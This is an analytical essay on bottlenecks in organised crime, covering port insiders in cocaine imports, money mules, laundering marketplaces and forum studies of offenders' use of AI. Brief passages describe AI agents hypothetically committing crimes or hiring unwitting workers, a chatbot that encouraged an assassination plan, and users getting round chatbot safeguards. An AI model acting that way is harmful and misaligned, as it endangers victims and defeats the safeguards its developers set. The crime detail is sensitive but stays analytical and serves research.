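Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents could hire people for the physical parts of a crime. An agent with payment details and an account on a freelance platform, such as Fiverr or Upwork, could contact, instruct and pay workers, who might not know they were helping with a crime.

Krook sets out three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and the agents hire people to help. Krook mainly asks who would be legally responsible in each case.

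AI agents can already advertise jobs for people on a website called RentAHuman. The tasks Krook found there were harmless, such as taking a photograph or tasting food. One advert from February 2026 asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. These adverts show that an agent can offer work, but not that people reliably do it, and some users call the site a scam.

Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot encouraged him, and the judge found that this was part of why he went ahead. Police arrested him before he could harm her. The case shows that a chatbot can strengthen a plan someone already has, which is different from recruiting a stranger to carry out someone else's plan.

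Conti offers better evidence that people will work for criminals without knowing it. The group advertised ordinary IT jobs on Russian job sites, and its managers lied or gave vague answers about what the work was for. Some employees still wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and could not find out their employer's name. An AI agent's recruits would probably have similar doubts. Disguise also works only for tasks that can seem innocent, such as delivering a parcel, and not for tasks such as beating someone.

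An agent's main advantage would be handling hundreds of applicants at once. This would help a group whose recruiters were short of time. If the group instead lacked people willing to take the risk, more adverts would mostly make it compete with other groups for the same recruits. Freelance platforms also keep records that police can request, and every stranger the agent hired could betray the group.

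## Transport, ports and corrupt insiders

Criminal groups need some people only because of where they work. A cocaine importer may need a particular container moved or released, and only someone authorised by the terminal can do that. Training a loyal member or hiring a talented outsider doesn't help. This reliance on insiders is well documented for cocaine entering Europe through container ports.

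### What a cocaine shipment needs

EU ports handle over 90 million containers a year, according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*, which summarises an April 2023 analysis from Europol and the ports of Antwerp, Hamburg/Bremerhaven and Rotterdam. Customs officers can open only a small share of these containers, so hiding drugs among legal goods often works. Retrieving the drugs is harder, because the container is on a guarded site and may belong to a company that knows nothing about them.

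*Corruption and drug trafficking in European ports* distinguishes between the information groups need about a shipment at this point, such as where the container is, and the physical access they need to it. Groups in Europe rarely control port operations, so they pay insiders who work in the port or for the companies and agencies that use it. A typical shipment involves several roles.

| Role | What the person supplies |
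|---|---|
| Supplier and loader abroad | The cocaine, and a place for it in a container going to the right port |
| Owner of an import company | A believable legal reason for the container's journey |
| Shipping or logistics employee | Up-to-date information about the container, and sometimes the means to release it |
| Port worker | Access to the container, or influence over where it stands |
| Customs or police officer | A warning, or a decision not to look |
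| Extraction team and driver | Labour, and willingness to risk arrest |

General knowledge cannot replace the three insiders in the middle of the table. Someone who had read everything published about container terminals would still not know where a particular container currently is, and would have no authority to move it even if they did. The same limits apply to an AI model trained on public text.

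Corrupting people in all these roles takes many accomplices, according to HSToday's account of the 2023 analysis. Groups have therefore turned to stealing the reference codes that shipping companies issue for collecting containers, which may require only one corrupt insider. The shipping newspaper TradeWinds reports that this method has grown since 2018 and that gangs have used it to move more than 200 tonnes of cocaine through the EU's two busiest ports.

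A group that needs fewer insiders also has fewer people who could betray it. Groups reduced the number they needed without AI, by finding a point in the process where one employee's access was enough.

### Who gets paid for the crossing

In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and the drug policy scholar Mark Kleiman argued that illegal drugs are expensive mainly because the people who handle them want to be paid for risking prison, violence and the loss of the goods. On this account, a large price increase between two points in the supply chain means that people are taking large risks between those points.

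Very roughly, a kilogram of cocaine costs €2,000 when it leaves South America, €25,000 at wholesale in Europe and €60,000 or more when dealers sell it by the gram. Prices vary widely by country and year, but increases of this size are normal. Shipping a kilogram of bananas on the same route can cost well under €1, so ordinary freight explains almost none of the €23,000 increase between South America and Europe.

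Part of that money goes to the extraction teams who get the drugs out of the port. They receive 7–15% of the shipment's value, according to Freight News' *Criminal networks infiltrate EU's biggest ports*. If a kilogram is worth €25,000, they receive €1,750 to €3,750 of it, about as much as the cocaine cost in South America. This is only 3–6% of the street price, so even if extraction became free, drug users would hardly notice a change in price, although importers would earn more.

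TradeWinds reports that corrupt insiders can receive hundreds of thousands of euros for supplying container codes. *Corruption and drug trafficking in European ports* describes bribes above €100,000 as the most extreme cases, so most are probably smaller. A €300,000 bribe would be 1.2% of the value of a one-tonne load but 24% of the value of a 50 kg load, so large importers can afford insiders whom small ones cannot.

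High pay alone does not prove that corrupt insiders are scarce, because it may only compensate them for the risk of prison. Scarcity is more likely if several groups also share the same insider, and Swedish research has found some sharing of this kind.

### How Swedish networks find insiders

*Facilitators of criminal networks* (Skinnari, Hurve and Monti, 2024) is a study of people in Sweden who misuse their jobs to help criminal networks. The research, done for Brå, the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, covered many sectors, including transport, banking, local government and the justice system.

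The full report in Swedish, *Möjliggörare för kriminella nätverk*, draws on three main sources. The researchers interviewed 93 people, five of whom had links to criminal networks. They analysed 148 cases, but only 44 clearly involved someone helping a criminal network. In the other 104, an employee had broken rules in a way that might have helped one. They also searched encrypted messages from 2019 to 2021, supplied by the police, and sampled the conversations of just over 30 users, 12 of whom clearly discussed facilitators.

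The messages contained constant requests for facilitators and offers of their help. Skinnari and colleagues conclude that demand is high but facilitators are probably few, and that one facilitator may help several people. Criminals like to keep a facilitator to themselves and often hide the person's identity even from their own associates, but they tolerate one who also works for others, particularly one with unusual knowledge. Together with the high bribes in ports, this suggests that some insiders are scarce as well as expensive.

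Networks most wanted information. An employee's knowledge of how a workplace runs could be as useful to them as secrets. Some facilitators did jobs that the network could have done or learned to do itself, such as moving goods. Others influenced official decisions or looked up sensitive records, which outsiders could not do. Knowledge from an AI model might replace some help of the first kind, but not the second.

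Only a few of the interviews and messages concerned port workers, so the study is stronger evidence about how networks recruit insiders in general than about ports. Those few described workers who made sure that a container of drugs arrived, was put in the right place and went on to the right destination, and insiders who passed on where guards and customs staff were.

Nearly all the offenders first searched their own contacts and those of people close to them. Many of the detected facilitators were relatives of network members, and others were childhood friends or customers. Relatives may be overrepresented, because investigators can trace a family tie more easily than a friendship. Selling cocaine gave some offenders contacts they could not otherwise have made, and a customer with drug debts and a useful job was an obvious target.

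The researchers sort facilitators into four types:

- Manipulated facilitators may not realise that they are helping a criminal network. Many work closely with clients, for instance in prisons or social services.
- Developed facilitators took their jobs honestly, and a network approached them later because of where they worked. This was the largest group.
- Profit-driven facilitators knowingly sell their help, often to several customers.
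- Placed facilitators applied for a job in order to help a network, usually because someone in it had encouraged them.

Persuading a developed facilitator could take time. The most skilful recruiters flattered people, took them to parties and began with small favours that did not seem clearly wrong. They seldom used threats at this stage, but did when a facilitator tried to stop. A few well-established networks researched candidates' interests on social media or waited until someone was vulnerable, but most recruiters relied on the contacts they happened to have.

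### Transport access in Australia

Morgan and Dowling tested whether groups with this kind of access tend to have larger drug businesses in *Enablers of illicit drug trafficking by organised crime groups*. They used intelligence on 927 groups that Australian police considered nationally significant. Of these, 779 had usable records, and 724 of those had at least two known members. The study covers the 587 that trafficked drugs.

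Police suspected 64 groups, or 10.9% of the total, of infiltrating or exploiting the transport sector, mostly shipping. About 31% of all groups had at least one professional facilitator among their members, such as a lawyer, accountant or public official. The share was 42% among those 64 groups and 30% among the rest.

The researchers had no figures for profit or quantity, so they looked at whether a group trafficked more than one type of drug, which earlier research had linked to higher profits and greater resilience. About 52% of the groups did. The researchers then used a regression to compare groups, controlling for size, criminal history, money laundering and other characteristics.

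Groups that exploited transport had 2.08 times the odds of trafficking several drugs (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.07). Police may have learned more about the groups they investigated, so Morgan and Dowling repeated the analysis using only the 281 groups that police had investigated or were investigating. The odds ratio rose to 3.72, with a very wide interval of 1.18 to 11.73. In this sample, the predicted probability of trafficking several drugs was 79% for groups that exploited transport and 56% for the others.

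Causation could run in either direction. A group with a reliable route can add another drug to it, but a group that sells several drugs can better afford to bribe someone. Trafficking several drugs is also an imperfect measure of output, since a group that imports only cocaine might move more than one that sells small amounts of several drugs.

About 340 of the groups imported or exported drugs. Even if all 64 groups that exploited transport were among them, over 80% of the 340 had no recorded access of this kind. This is some evidence against the idea that every importer needs its own insider. Some of these groups may have paid another group to move the drugs, or used methods that needed no insider. Police may also have missed many insiders, so the true share with access is probably higher.

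### Europol's list of 731 networks

Europol's June 2026 report, subtitled *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, covers 731 networks that European countries and their partners consider the most threatening. Of the 821 networks on the 2024 list, 198 remain and 623 are no longer included. The other 533 networks in the 2026 report are new.

This turnover is weak evidence of how long networks survive. Each country used its own criteria to choose which networks to submit, and decided how many. Europol also counted a network as gone if it received no update on that network. Some of the "new" networks may have operated for years before a country put them on the list.

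The networks that stayed were larger and older than those that left. They also more often bribed people and set up legal businesses, while those that left rarely used corruption. Bribery may have protected the networks that stayed, but networks that have existed for decades have also had more time to make contacts. Both explanations fit the Swedish finding that most offenders depend on people they already know.

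Europol found that 85% of the networks use legal businesses, compared with 86% in the previous edition of its report (Taipei Times, 2024). Drug networks account for most of this use, because legal companies give them transport, storage and a reason to trade. One network linked to an Ecuadorian cartel used fruit exporters to hide cocaine in legitimate cargo.

The trend in corruption is less clear. eucrim's *Key features of most threatening criminal networks in the EU* reports that 71% of the networks used it in 2024, but the 2026 report gives no comparable share. It says that some networks do not use corruption, and that those that do mainly want information about investigations, favours, or help with tasks such as getting drugs out of port containers.

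Europol describes smugglers who avoid ports by transferring cocaine between ships at sea and landing it on beaches or in small marinas. This alternative limits how much port insiders can charge importers, but it requires boats, crews and landing places, which are also scarce.

At the report's launch, Europol's acting head, Jürgen Ebner, said that all crime "is accelerated by AI and technology" (Euronews, 2026). The report makes the same general claim, but its passages on AI don't cover ports or the recruitment of insiders, so it offers no evidence that AI has eased this constraint.

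### What AI could change

AI could make it much easier to find insiders. It could search public profiles for people whose jobs might be useful, which few Swedish networks did, and help a clumsy recruiter write more persuasively. Since most offenders in the Swedish study could reach only people they or their associates knew, this might help groups that have money but no contacts in a port.

A criminal group that approaches strangers risks being reported. Suppose 2% of the people it contacts agree to help, 10% report it and the rest ignore it. If one report is enough to ruin the plan, the group's chance of recruiting someone before that happens is 2 in 12, or about 17%. Contacting ten times as many people does not improve these odds. If AI made the messages persuasive enough that 4% agreed, and 10% still reported the group, the chance would rise to 4 in 14, or about 29%. An evaluation that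 counted only how many people agreed would show a doubling, but would not measure the remaining 71% chance that someone reports the group first.

Reports may be less dangerous than this example assumes, because some people in the Swedish study said they had to push employers to investigate warning signs. AI might also help more with manipulated facilitators, who have no reason to report a request that seems innocent. However, the skilful recruiters in the study built relationships partly by going out with people, which a chatbot cannot do.

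Forging documents is easier for AI, since much of the work is producing convincing text and images. In a case at the port of Genoa, cigarette smugglers relied on port workers, a company that helped them avoid inspections and an IT specialist who hid the recipients' identities in customs papers. Europol's account suggests that AI might have done some of the specialist's work, but AI could not have replaced the port workers. A forged document is also of little use when an official can check it against a database, unless someone changes the database too.

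AI could also help plan routes, which would be worth most to groups that are short of port insiders. Suppose an importer's insiders can handle ten loads of 100 kg a month, and customs seize two of them. If better planning halved the losses, the importer would deliver nine loads instead of eight, and the extra load would be worth €2.5 million at the rough wholesale price used earlier. An importer with unlimited port access could simply replace a seized load, at a cost of €200,000 for the cocaine in South America plus the costs of moving it.

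But the information that would improve a plan most, such as which containers customs intend to inspect, is not public. A model can analyse this information once a group has it, but getting it usually takes an insider or access to the computer that holds it.

### When access becomes a computer problem

Modern ports use software to make some decisions that people used to make. Criminal groups sometimes find it harder to build a network of corrupt workers in automated terminals, and PortNews reports that they can use stolen container codes instead. Automation can thus remove one kind of insider while making computer access more valuable.

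Criminals were attacking port systems well before current AI models existed. A Dutch cocaine network, for example, hired two hackers to help find its containers. In a later case, cocaine traffickers working with a capable hacker still used an insider to get into the systems of a container terminal in Antwerp. The hacker gained access after an employee there connected a device carrying malicious software. Dutch prosecutors in that case relied partly on intercepted messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service.

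A system such as OpenAI's Astra has the kind of skill the traffickers had to hire. If a group could use such a system without the developer stopping it, the group might also get shipment information or container codes without bribing an insider. For this part of the crime, a test of whether an AI agent can break into a realistic port system would measure something that limits importers.

The group would still have to send someone to collect the container. Extraction teams already receive 7–15% of a shipment's value, and cheap access to codes would increase demand for them, so they might become the next bottleneck. Ports could also tie each release to a particular haulier and driver and check the driver's identity at the gate. Using a stolen code would then again require an insider, either a corrupt driver or a corrupt guard.

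## Getting the money out

A fraudster who has stolen someone's bank password still has to get the money out of the account and keep it. The bank can reverse a transfer, freeze the account that received it and look up who owns that account. Drug importers have already been paid, but often in cash, and buying a house with unexplained banknotes attracts attention.

### Why stolen passwords are cheap

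Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, who had earlier blamed cheating for the low price of stolen card numbers, argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) that the supply of stolen passwords does not limit bank fraud. They restrict their claim to US consumer accounts.

Their argument starts from a US rule, Regulation E, which limits a customer's loss from electronic theft to $50. Most banks refund the full loss. Suppose a thief with only a password could send money where nobody could trace or recover it. Any customer could then do the same with their own money, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not afford to promise refunds if this worked, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password. Cash withdrawals and other payments they cannot reverse require more than a password, such as a card and PIN.

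The thief therefore needs a money mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule who believes the work is a real job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses the $8,100 already wired to the thief. If the mule cannot pay, a bank bears the loss.

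Banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money, so each mule is useful only briefly. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed over 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. At $8,100 per transfer, a gang that wanted $1 million would need 124 mules. Bank logins were far easier to get. Researchers studying one network of infected computers found 8,310 stolen logins in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The technology company Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule.

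The amount a gang can extract is roughly

money out = mule accounts × transfers per account × amount per transfer

Stolen passwords do not appear in this formula because the gang already has more than it can use. Florêncio and Herley name both mule recruitment and banks' fraud detection as possible bottlenecks, while their earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, singles out recruitment. Recruitment and detection are hard to separate because better detection reduces the number of transfers per account, so a gang needs more mules.

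Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that sellers asked for at most about 5% of an account's balance, which would leave 95% for whoever could empty it, but they also warn that nobody had seen such a sale go through, so the asking prices may mean little. Actual thefts are more convincing evidence. In five that Krebs described, all from businesses and other organisations, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken.

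*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their own losses. This is a good objection to the claim that mules are the real victims. It weakens the claim about bottlenecks less, because a thief who robs a business also needs an account to receive the money.

### Instant payments and cryptocurrency

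Instant payments arrive within seconds, and the sender's bank usually cannot recall them. This weakens Florêncio and Herley's assumption that banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer. If the bank cannot take the money back, the mule owes nothing and someone else bears the loss.

Instant payments loosen the constraint because a gang can now move the money on before anyone notices, so each account may handle several payments instead of one. But the gang still needs an account to receive the money, and the bank can still freeze that account.

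Cryptocurrency makes a bigger difference. When a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to scammers, no bank can reverse the payment, and the scammers do not need a mule. To turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend, they still need an account at an exchange, which may check identities, or someone willing to swap it for cash.

But many customers will not pay in cryptocurrency. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, analysed two years of records leaked from the booter vDOS. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. A romance scammer can spend weeks persuading a victim to buy cryptocurrency, but a booter can hardly do that for a subscription costing a few dollars. Payment therefore probably remains a tighter constraint for groups that sell cheap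 things to the public.

### Following spam to the bank

Some of the best evidence that the need to collect payment can limit an online trade comes from spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam emails to the banks that took the customers' money. Most spammers were only advertisers. Businesses called affiliate programmes ran the online shops, took payments and arranged delivery, and typically paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale.

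The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They collected almost a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from anti-spam companies and some from infected computers that the researchers kept under observation.
2. Their software visited sites covering 98% of the links and recorded which companies had registered the domain names and hosted the pages.
3. They grouped similar pages and kept those selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. These belonged to 45 affiliate programmes.
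4. They tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and the card issuer's records showed which bank each seller had used.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 orders. Three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan served over 60%. The researchers could not observe sales, so these are shares of spam, and a heavily advertised shop may have sold very little. They also assumed that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, although their orders revealed two exceptions.

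A few suppliers can dominate the market for something that is not scarce. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could buy new ones elsewhere for less than a dollar each. They could also rent a thousand hacked computers for $5 to $200. A new account for taking card payments, however, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. The researchers kept ordering for four months after the study and found only one bank they had not already seen.

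### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Brand owners soon began to attack this part of the trade by buying counterfeit goods, reporting the sellers to the card networks and asking the networks to act against the banks involved. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

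Accounts also close for other reasons, which gave the researchers a comparison. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts stopped working.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
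| No further order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers to other banks, but it is less certain from these numbers whether they also put sellers out of business. Pharmacies failed slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Software sellers failed about twice as often after a complaint, but with so few accounts this could be chance (exact test, p = 0.17). Some orders may also have failed only because the seller recognised a test purchase and refused it.

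Messages from the sellers are stronger evidence. In late November 2011, the pirated-software programme OEMPay told its advertisers to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A forum user soon wrote that all such programmes had closed, though at least two survived by removing the complaining company's software from their shops. A Latvian bank that several programmes used also collapsed at about the same time, so the complaints may not fully explain the closures.

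The company behind the software campaign was unusually thorough, pursuing every programme and complaining again whenever one found a new account. Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and faced less consistent pressure. They survived partly by disguising their sales as groceries or cosmetics and by demanding identity documents from new customers, though the identity checks scared away real buyers as well as investigators. One advertiser said only about 10% of its orders now went through.

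Changing banks was expensive even for sellers that stayed in business. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and could keep it if the seller broke the rules. If a bank kept 180 days' worth, the seller would lose 18 days' revenue. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, gives a profit margin of 16.3% for this kind of business, so the loss would equal about 110 days' profit.

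This is better evidence of a bottleneck than a description of the spam trade, which would show that sellers need domains, servers, suppliers and banks but not which of these are scarce. Levchenko and colleagues compared how easily sellers could replace each one and predicted that losing banks would hurt them most. The complaints then tested this prediction. Losing bank accounts closed some programmes completely, whereas earlier attempts to suspend domains had achieved little because spammers quickly found ways around them.

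OEMPay's message also shows that it had more customers than it could charge, which a fall in sales would not show. Payment was therefore its binding constraint at that moment, and better advertising would have earned it nothing. It is less clear that payment had limited its sales before the complaints began.

Sellers later adapted. According to McCoy (2016), dishonest payment companies built systems to block test purchases while letting real customers through, and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

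### Launderers in large cocaine cases

Drug importers mostly need to move cash abroad or make it appear to come from a legal source. In *Using strangers for money*, Soudijn (2014) examined how often they hire someone to do this. He studied 31 large Dutch investigations into cocaine importers, completed between 2007 and 2011 and involving at least 49 tonnes of cocaine. He defined a financial facilitator as anyone who gave essential help with laundering, with or without financial training.

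Nearly half the cases involved at least one facilitator (14 in Soudijn's text, 15 in his table). He describes 23 facilitators, of whom seven moved money between countries. Five of these were underground bankers, who settle debts with partners abroad instead of carrying cash across borders. The other two sent couriers to Colombia with an average of €400,000 each. Deposits in one set of records totalled more than €50 million over 12 months, which would take about 125 courier trips at that average.

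The other 16 made criminal money look legal. In one case, a company in Dubai "lent" a trafficker the money for a house, but the money was the trafficker's own. In another, a facilitator invented a job for a trafficker or his wife so that a bank would grant a mortgage. None of the 16 was a registered lawyer or accountant.

Earlier studies had found far fewer professional launderers. In a Canadian study of 129 criminal groups, for example, 8% of the launderers were professionals and 80% were laundering their own money. Many of those offenders may not have earned enough to need help. But Soudijn also suspected that police had not looked for professionals, so he checked the internal plans for each of his 31 investigations.

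His table shows that police found a facilitator in 13 of the 16 cases where they had planned from the start to examine money, and in only two of the other 15. Many of those 15 began with an urgent tip about a shipment. The police seized the drugs, arrested the people involved and moved on to the next case. A researcher who used only the resulting files would conclude that these importers had no launderers.

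If the rate of 13 in 16 applied to all 31 cases, about 25 would have involved a facilitator. That estimate may be too high, because police may have planned a financial investigation when they already had signs of a launderer. Soudijn thinks this bias is small, because some of the plans aimed only to confiscate assets and investigators came across the facilitators later.

Levi and Soudijn suggest only that the availability of launderers "might be a constraint" on criminals' expansion in some places, and the fact that criminals hire launderers does not prove that they are scarce. Among the importers in the Dutch cases who found a facilitator, the smallest known quantity was only 27 kg, in a shipment that failed. The study covers only established importers, though, and a newcomer with cash to launder may not know anyone who can help.

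### Laundering marketplaces

Groups can now find launderers through guarantee marketplaces, which are networks of chat groups where thousands of vendors sell services to fraudsters. The marketplace holds a deposit from each vendor and can use it to compensate customers the vendor cheats. Escrow addressed the same problem of trust on older criminal forums. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* describes three large marketplaces, all Chinese-language and based on the messaging app Telegram. They take payment in the stablecoin USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar.

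The largest was Huione Guarantee, which handled at least $31 billion after it opened in 2021. AlphaBay, one of the anonymous markets where van Wegberg and colleagues counted sales of cybercrime tools, handled about $1 billion. In May 2025, the US Treasury moved to cut Huione's parent company off from the financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of its channels. Huione closed, but it encouraged vendors to move to Tudou Guarantee, which it partly owned. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police.

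A competitor, Xinbi Guarantee, then took the lead. Telegram had banned its channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi opened new ones. Reddick (2026) reports in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that on 9 September 2026 the US government sanctioned Xinbi and announced the seizure of $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. Xinbi's main channel went offline. It had been handling about $35 million a day, so the seizure equalled about a day and a half of trade.

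Tether, the company that issues USDT, helped by freezing wallets. The authorities can therefore sometimes get at cryptocurrency payments, even though no bank can reverse them. Xinbi told users that it would switch to a different stablecoin that is harder to seize. Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, who also wrote the RUSI commentary, expects Xinbi to try to rebuild but find it very difficult.

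The marketplaces have so far been easy to replace. This is weaker evidence that the launderers who use them are easy to replace, since most seem to have kept working and changed only where they advertised. But it suggests that a scam group with money and the right contacts can buy laundering on a very large scale.

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* puts the 2020 total at $10 billion. These figures are hard to check because, according to The Standard, Chainalysis declined to give Reuters a detailed explanation of its methods. Part of the growth may come from better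 detection.

The marketplaces' vendors still use mule bank accounts, alongside cryptocurrency and online gambling. According to the Union of Arab Banks' *Chinese-Language Money Laundering Networks Processed $16.1B in Illicit Crypto*, Chainalysis found that services dealing in tainted cryptocurrency reached $1 billion in volume within 236 days, while mule networks took longer to grow. That fits Florêncio and Herley's view that people with bank accounts are hard to recruit in large numbers. A scam group that hires a launderer passes on this recruitment problem and pays for it in the fee.

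### AI and the supply of accounts

AI could help a group open accounts without recruiting people who might keep the money or inform on the group. In 2011, a thief who wanted an account under a false name had to visit a bank branch with forged documents and stand in front of a camera. Many banks now let customers open accounts by sending a photograph of an identity card and a short video of their face. AI can generate both, and can also help build a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details into a fictitious person.

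There is little direct evidence that offenders have used AI this way on a large scale. Reddick reports that vendors on Xinbi offered deepfake technology, which produces fake video or audio of a person. That suggests demand, but buyers may want it for video calls with victims rather than for identity checks. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT mainly for messages to victims.

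AI could also recruit mules. Like other criminal recruiting, this is mostly messaging, but gangs have to keep doing it because most mules last for only one transfer. A gang that needs 124 mules to collect $1 million might have to talk to thousands of people. But as with other recruits, automation would help a gang that is short of recruiters more than a gang that is short of willing people.

Banks can respond by freezing accounts sooner. Suppose a gang has 40 accounts, each of which receives three payments of $2,000 before the bank freezes it. The gang collects $240,000. If AI doubles the number of accounts, the total rises to $480,000. But if the bank also starts freezing each account after one payment, the total falls to $160,000. An evaluation that counted only how many fake applications a bank accepted would record a doubling in both cases.

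Banks use AI for this detection, and they have an advantage because they can see how millions of genuine customers behave. Their main difficulty is avoiding false alarms. If a bank has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to mules, a system that catches 90% of the mules but also flags 1% of honest customers will flag 9,000 mules and 99,900 honest people. The bank could not freeze all those accounts without causing an uproar. If the system flagged only 0.1% of honest customers, nearly half the flagged accounts would belong to mules, and the bank could act much faster.

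## What offenders have done with AI so far

Offenders have been able to use capable chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two studies of criminal forums, one with data up to January 2026 and the other up to July, found that AI had changed little for most people there. But in November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The forum studies and the NCSC report covered different offenders and periods, so both could be right.

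### How much the forum researchers read

Hughes and colleagues closely read 3,203 of their 97,895 threads up to December 2025. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics a program had identified. The language model selected the other 2,603, so AI-assisted programming makes up a far larger share of the sample than of the forums.

The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. The total grew about four times as fast in 2026 as before, which may reflect greater interest in AI or a change in what the researchers collected. They read 575 threads for this update. The language model had picked 548 of them, and only 27 came solely from the other samples, so the 2026 findings probably overstate programming even more than the earlier ones.

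### Beginners and skilled users

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "dark AI", chatbots without safeguards, supposedly adapted for crime. Most replies asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots to learn a skill or build a working tool. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a familiar trick.

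Beginners who tried ordinary chatbots often did not know what to ask for, or could not tell which part of the code they got was broken. They also had an easier option, because the forums were full of free, working scripts. Compared with those, even an AI that programs fairly well adds little.

Many beginners also come to a forum to learn from other members and to belong to a group of hackers. Forum users complained when chatbot-written posts began to replace conversation.

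Safeguards seem to have made access harder. From late 2024, users complained that ways around the restrictions on the main chatbots usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open models, which people can download and run themselves, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that safeguards work. But access was probably not the beginners' only problem, since those who got past the restrictions also reported little success.

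Skilled programmers did better with AI. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Most of these stories were about people's legitimate jobs and hobbies. When users described criminal projects, AI still mainly helped with ordinary programming. The researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a language model to discover a new security flaw or to make malware harder to detect.

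Skilled users saved time with AI but spent some of it checking the AI's code. The saving also mattered less than it would in a software company, because most of these crimes already relied on copied or automated tools. Lack of skill therefore held beginners back, and AI did not remove that obstacle, but something other than skill limited what skilled users earned.

### Spam and romance fraud

AI spread fastest in schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as filling websites with articles to attract visitors from search engines and earn money from adverts. People who did this had always needed automation, and language models made the writing cheaper.

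AI also reduced what each article earned. From 2024, forum users complained that they were losing visitors to chatbots and to the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. Many responded by producing even more articles. They still had to edit much of the text by hand, because search engines could push obviously automated sites down the rankings. Other small schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

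Romance fraudsters, and people who sell sexual chat under a false identity, used AI mainly to try to talk to more people at once, make a few conversations more convincing, or get fake accounts past identity checks. In early 2025, one user claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice, supply photographs as proof of identity and occasionally appear on video calls with a generated face. The user was describing their own success, on a forum where people have reasons to boast.

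AI-generated conversation created a new problem for these sellers. Forum users reported that potential victims had become more suspicious and that some now preferred romantic chatbots to people. One seller who worked with a real woman was advised to emphasise that she was real and charge more. The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests that AI can do much of the talking, but the forum posts suggest that fraudsters who automate it may run short of people willing to believe them.

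Up to the end of 2025, users barely discussed using AI agents for the routine work of running a booter, managing infected computers or cashing out. Hughes and colleagues consider this work a key obstacle to growth. In 2026, some users described agents that handled dull administrative tasks. They also described more use of large collections of mobile phones to make automated accounts look genuine.

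### Software that nobody bought

From January 2026, forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate software companies were doing. It then became common for users to announce finishing a project with AI and later complain that they could not make money from it. Others said that software prices were falling and freelance work was disappearing. In one typical thread about personal finances, people were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

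These complaints are some of the most direct evidence available about what limits offenders. The people complaining had lacked the time or ability to build the software. They got it with AI, but their income did not rise, probably because they had no customers.

Competition may explain part of this. Suppose a market has 100 customers a month and 50 people who can build what they want, so each seller averages two sales. If AI enables another 150 people to build the same product and the number of customers stays the same, each seller averages half a sale, even though the newcomers have overcome a real barrier to entry. The entrepreneurship framework that Hughes and colleagues use calls this saturation. A test that gave one person an AI system and measured what they could build would miss it, because that person would have no competitors.

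The complaints may also exaggerate the pattern. Someone whose AI-built product sold well would have little reason to complain and good reason to keep that from rivals.

### Who stays silent

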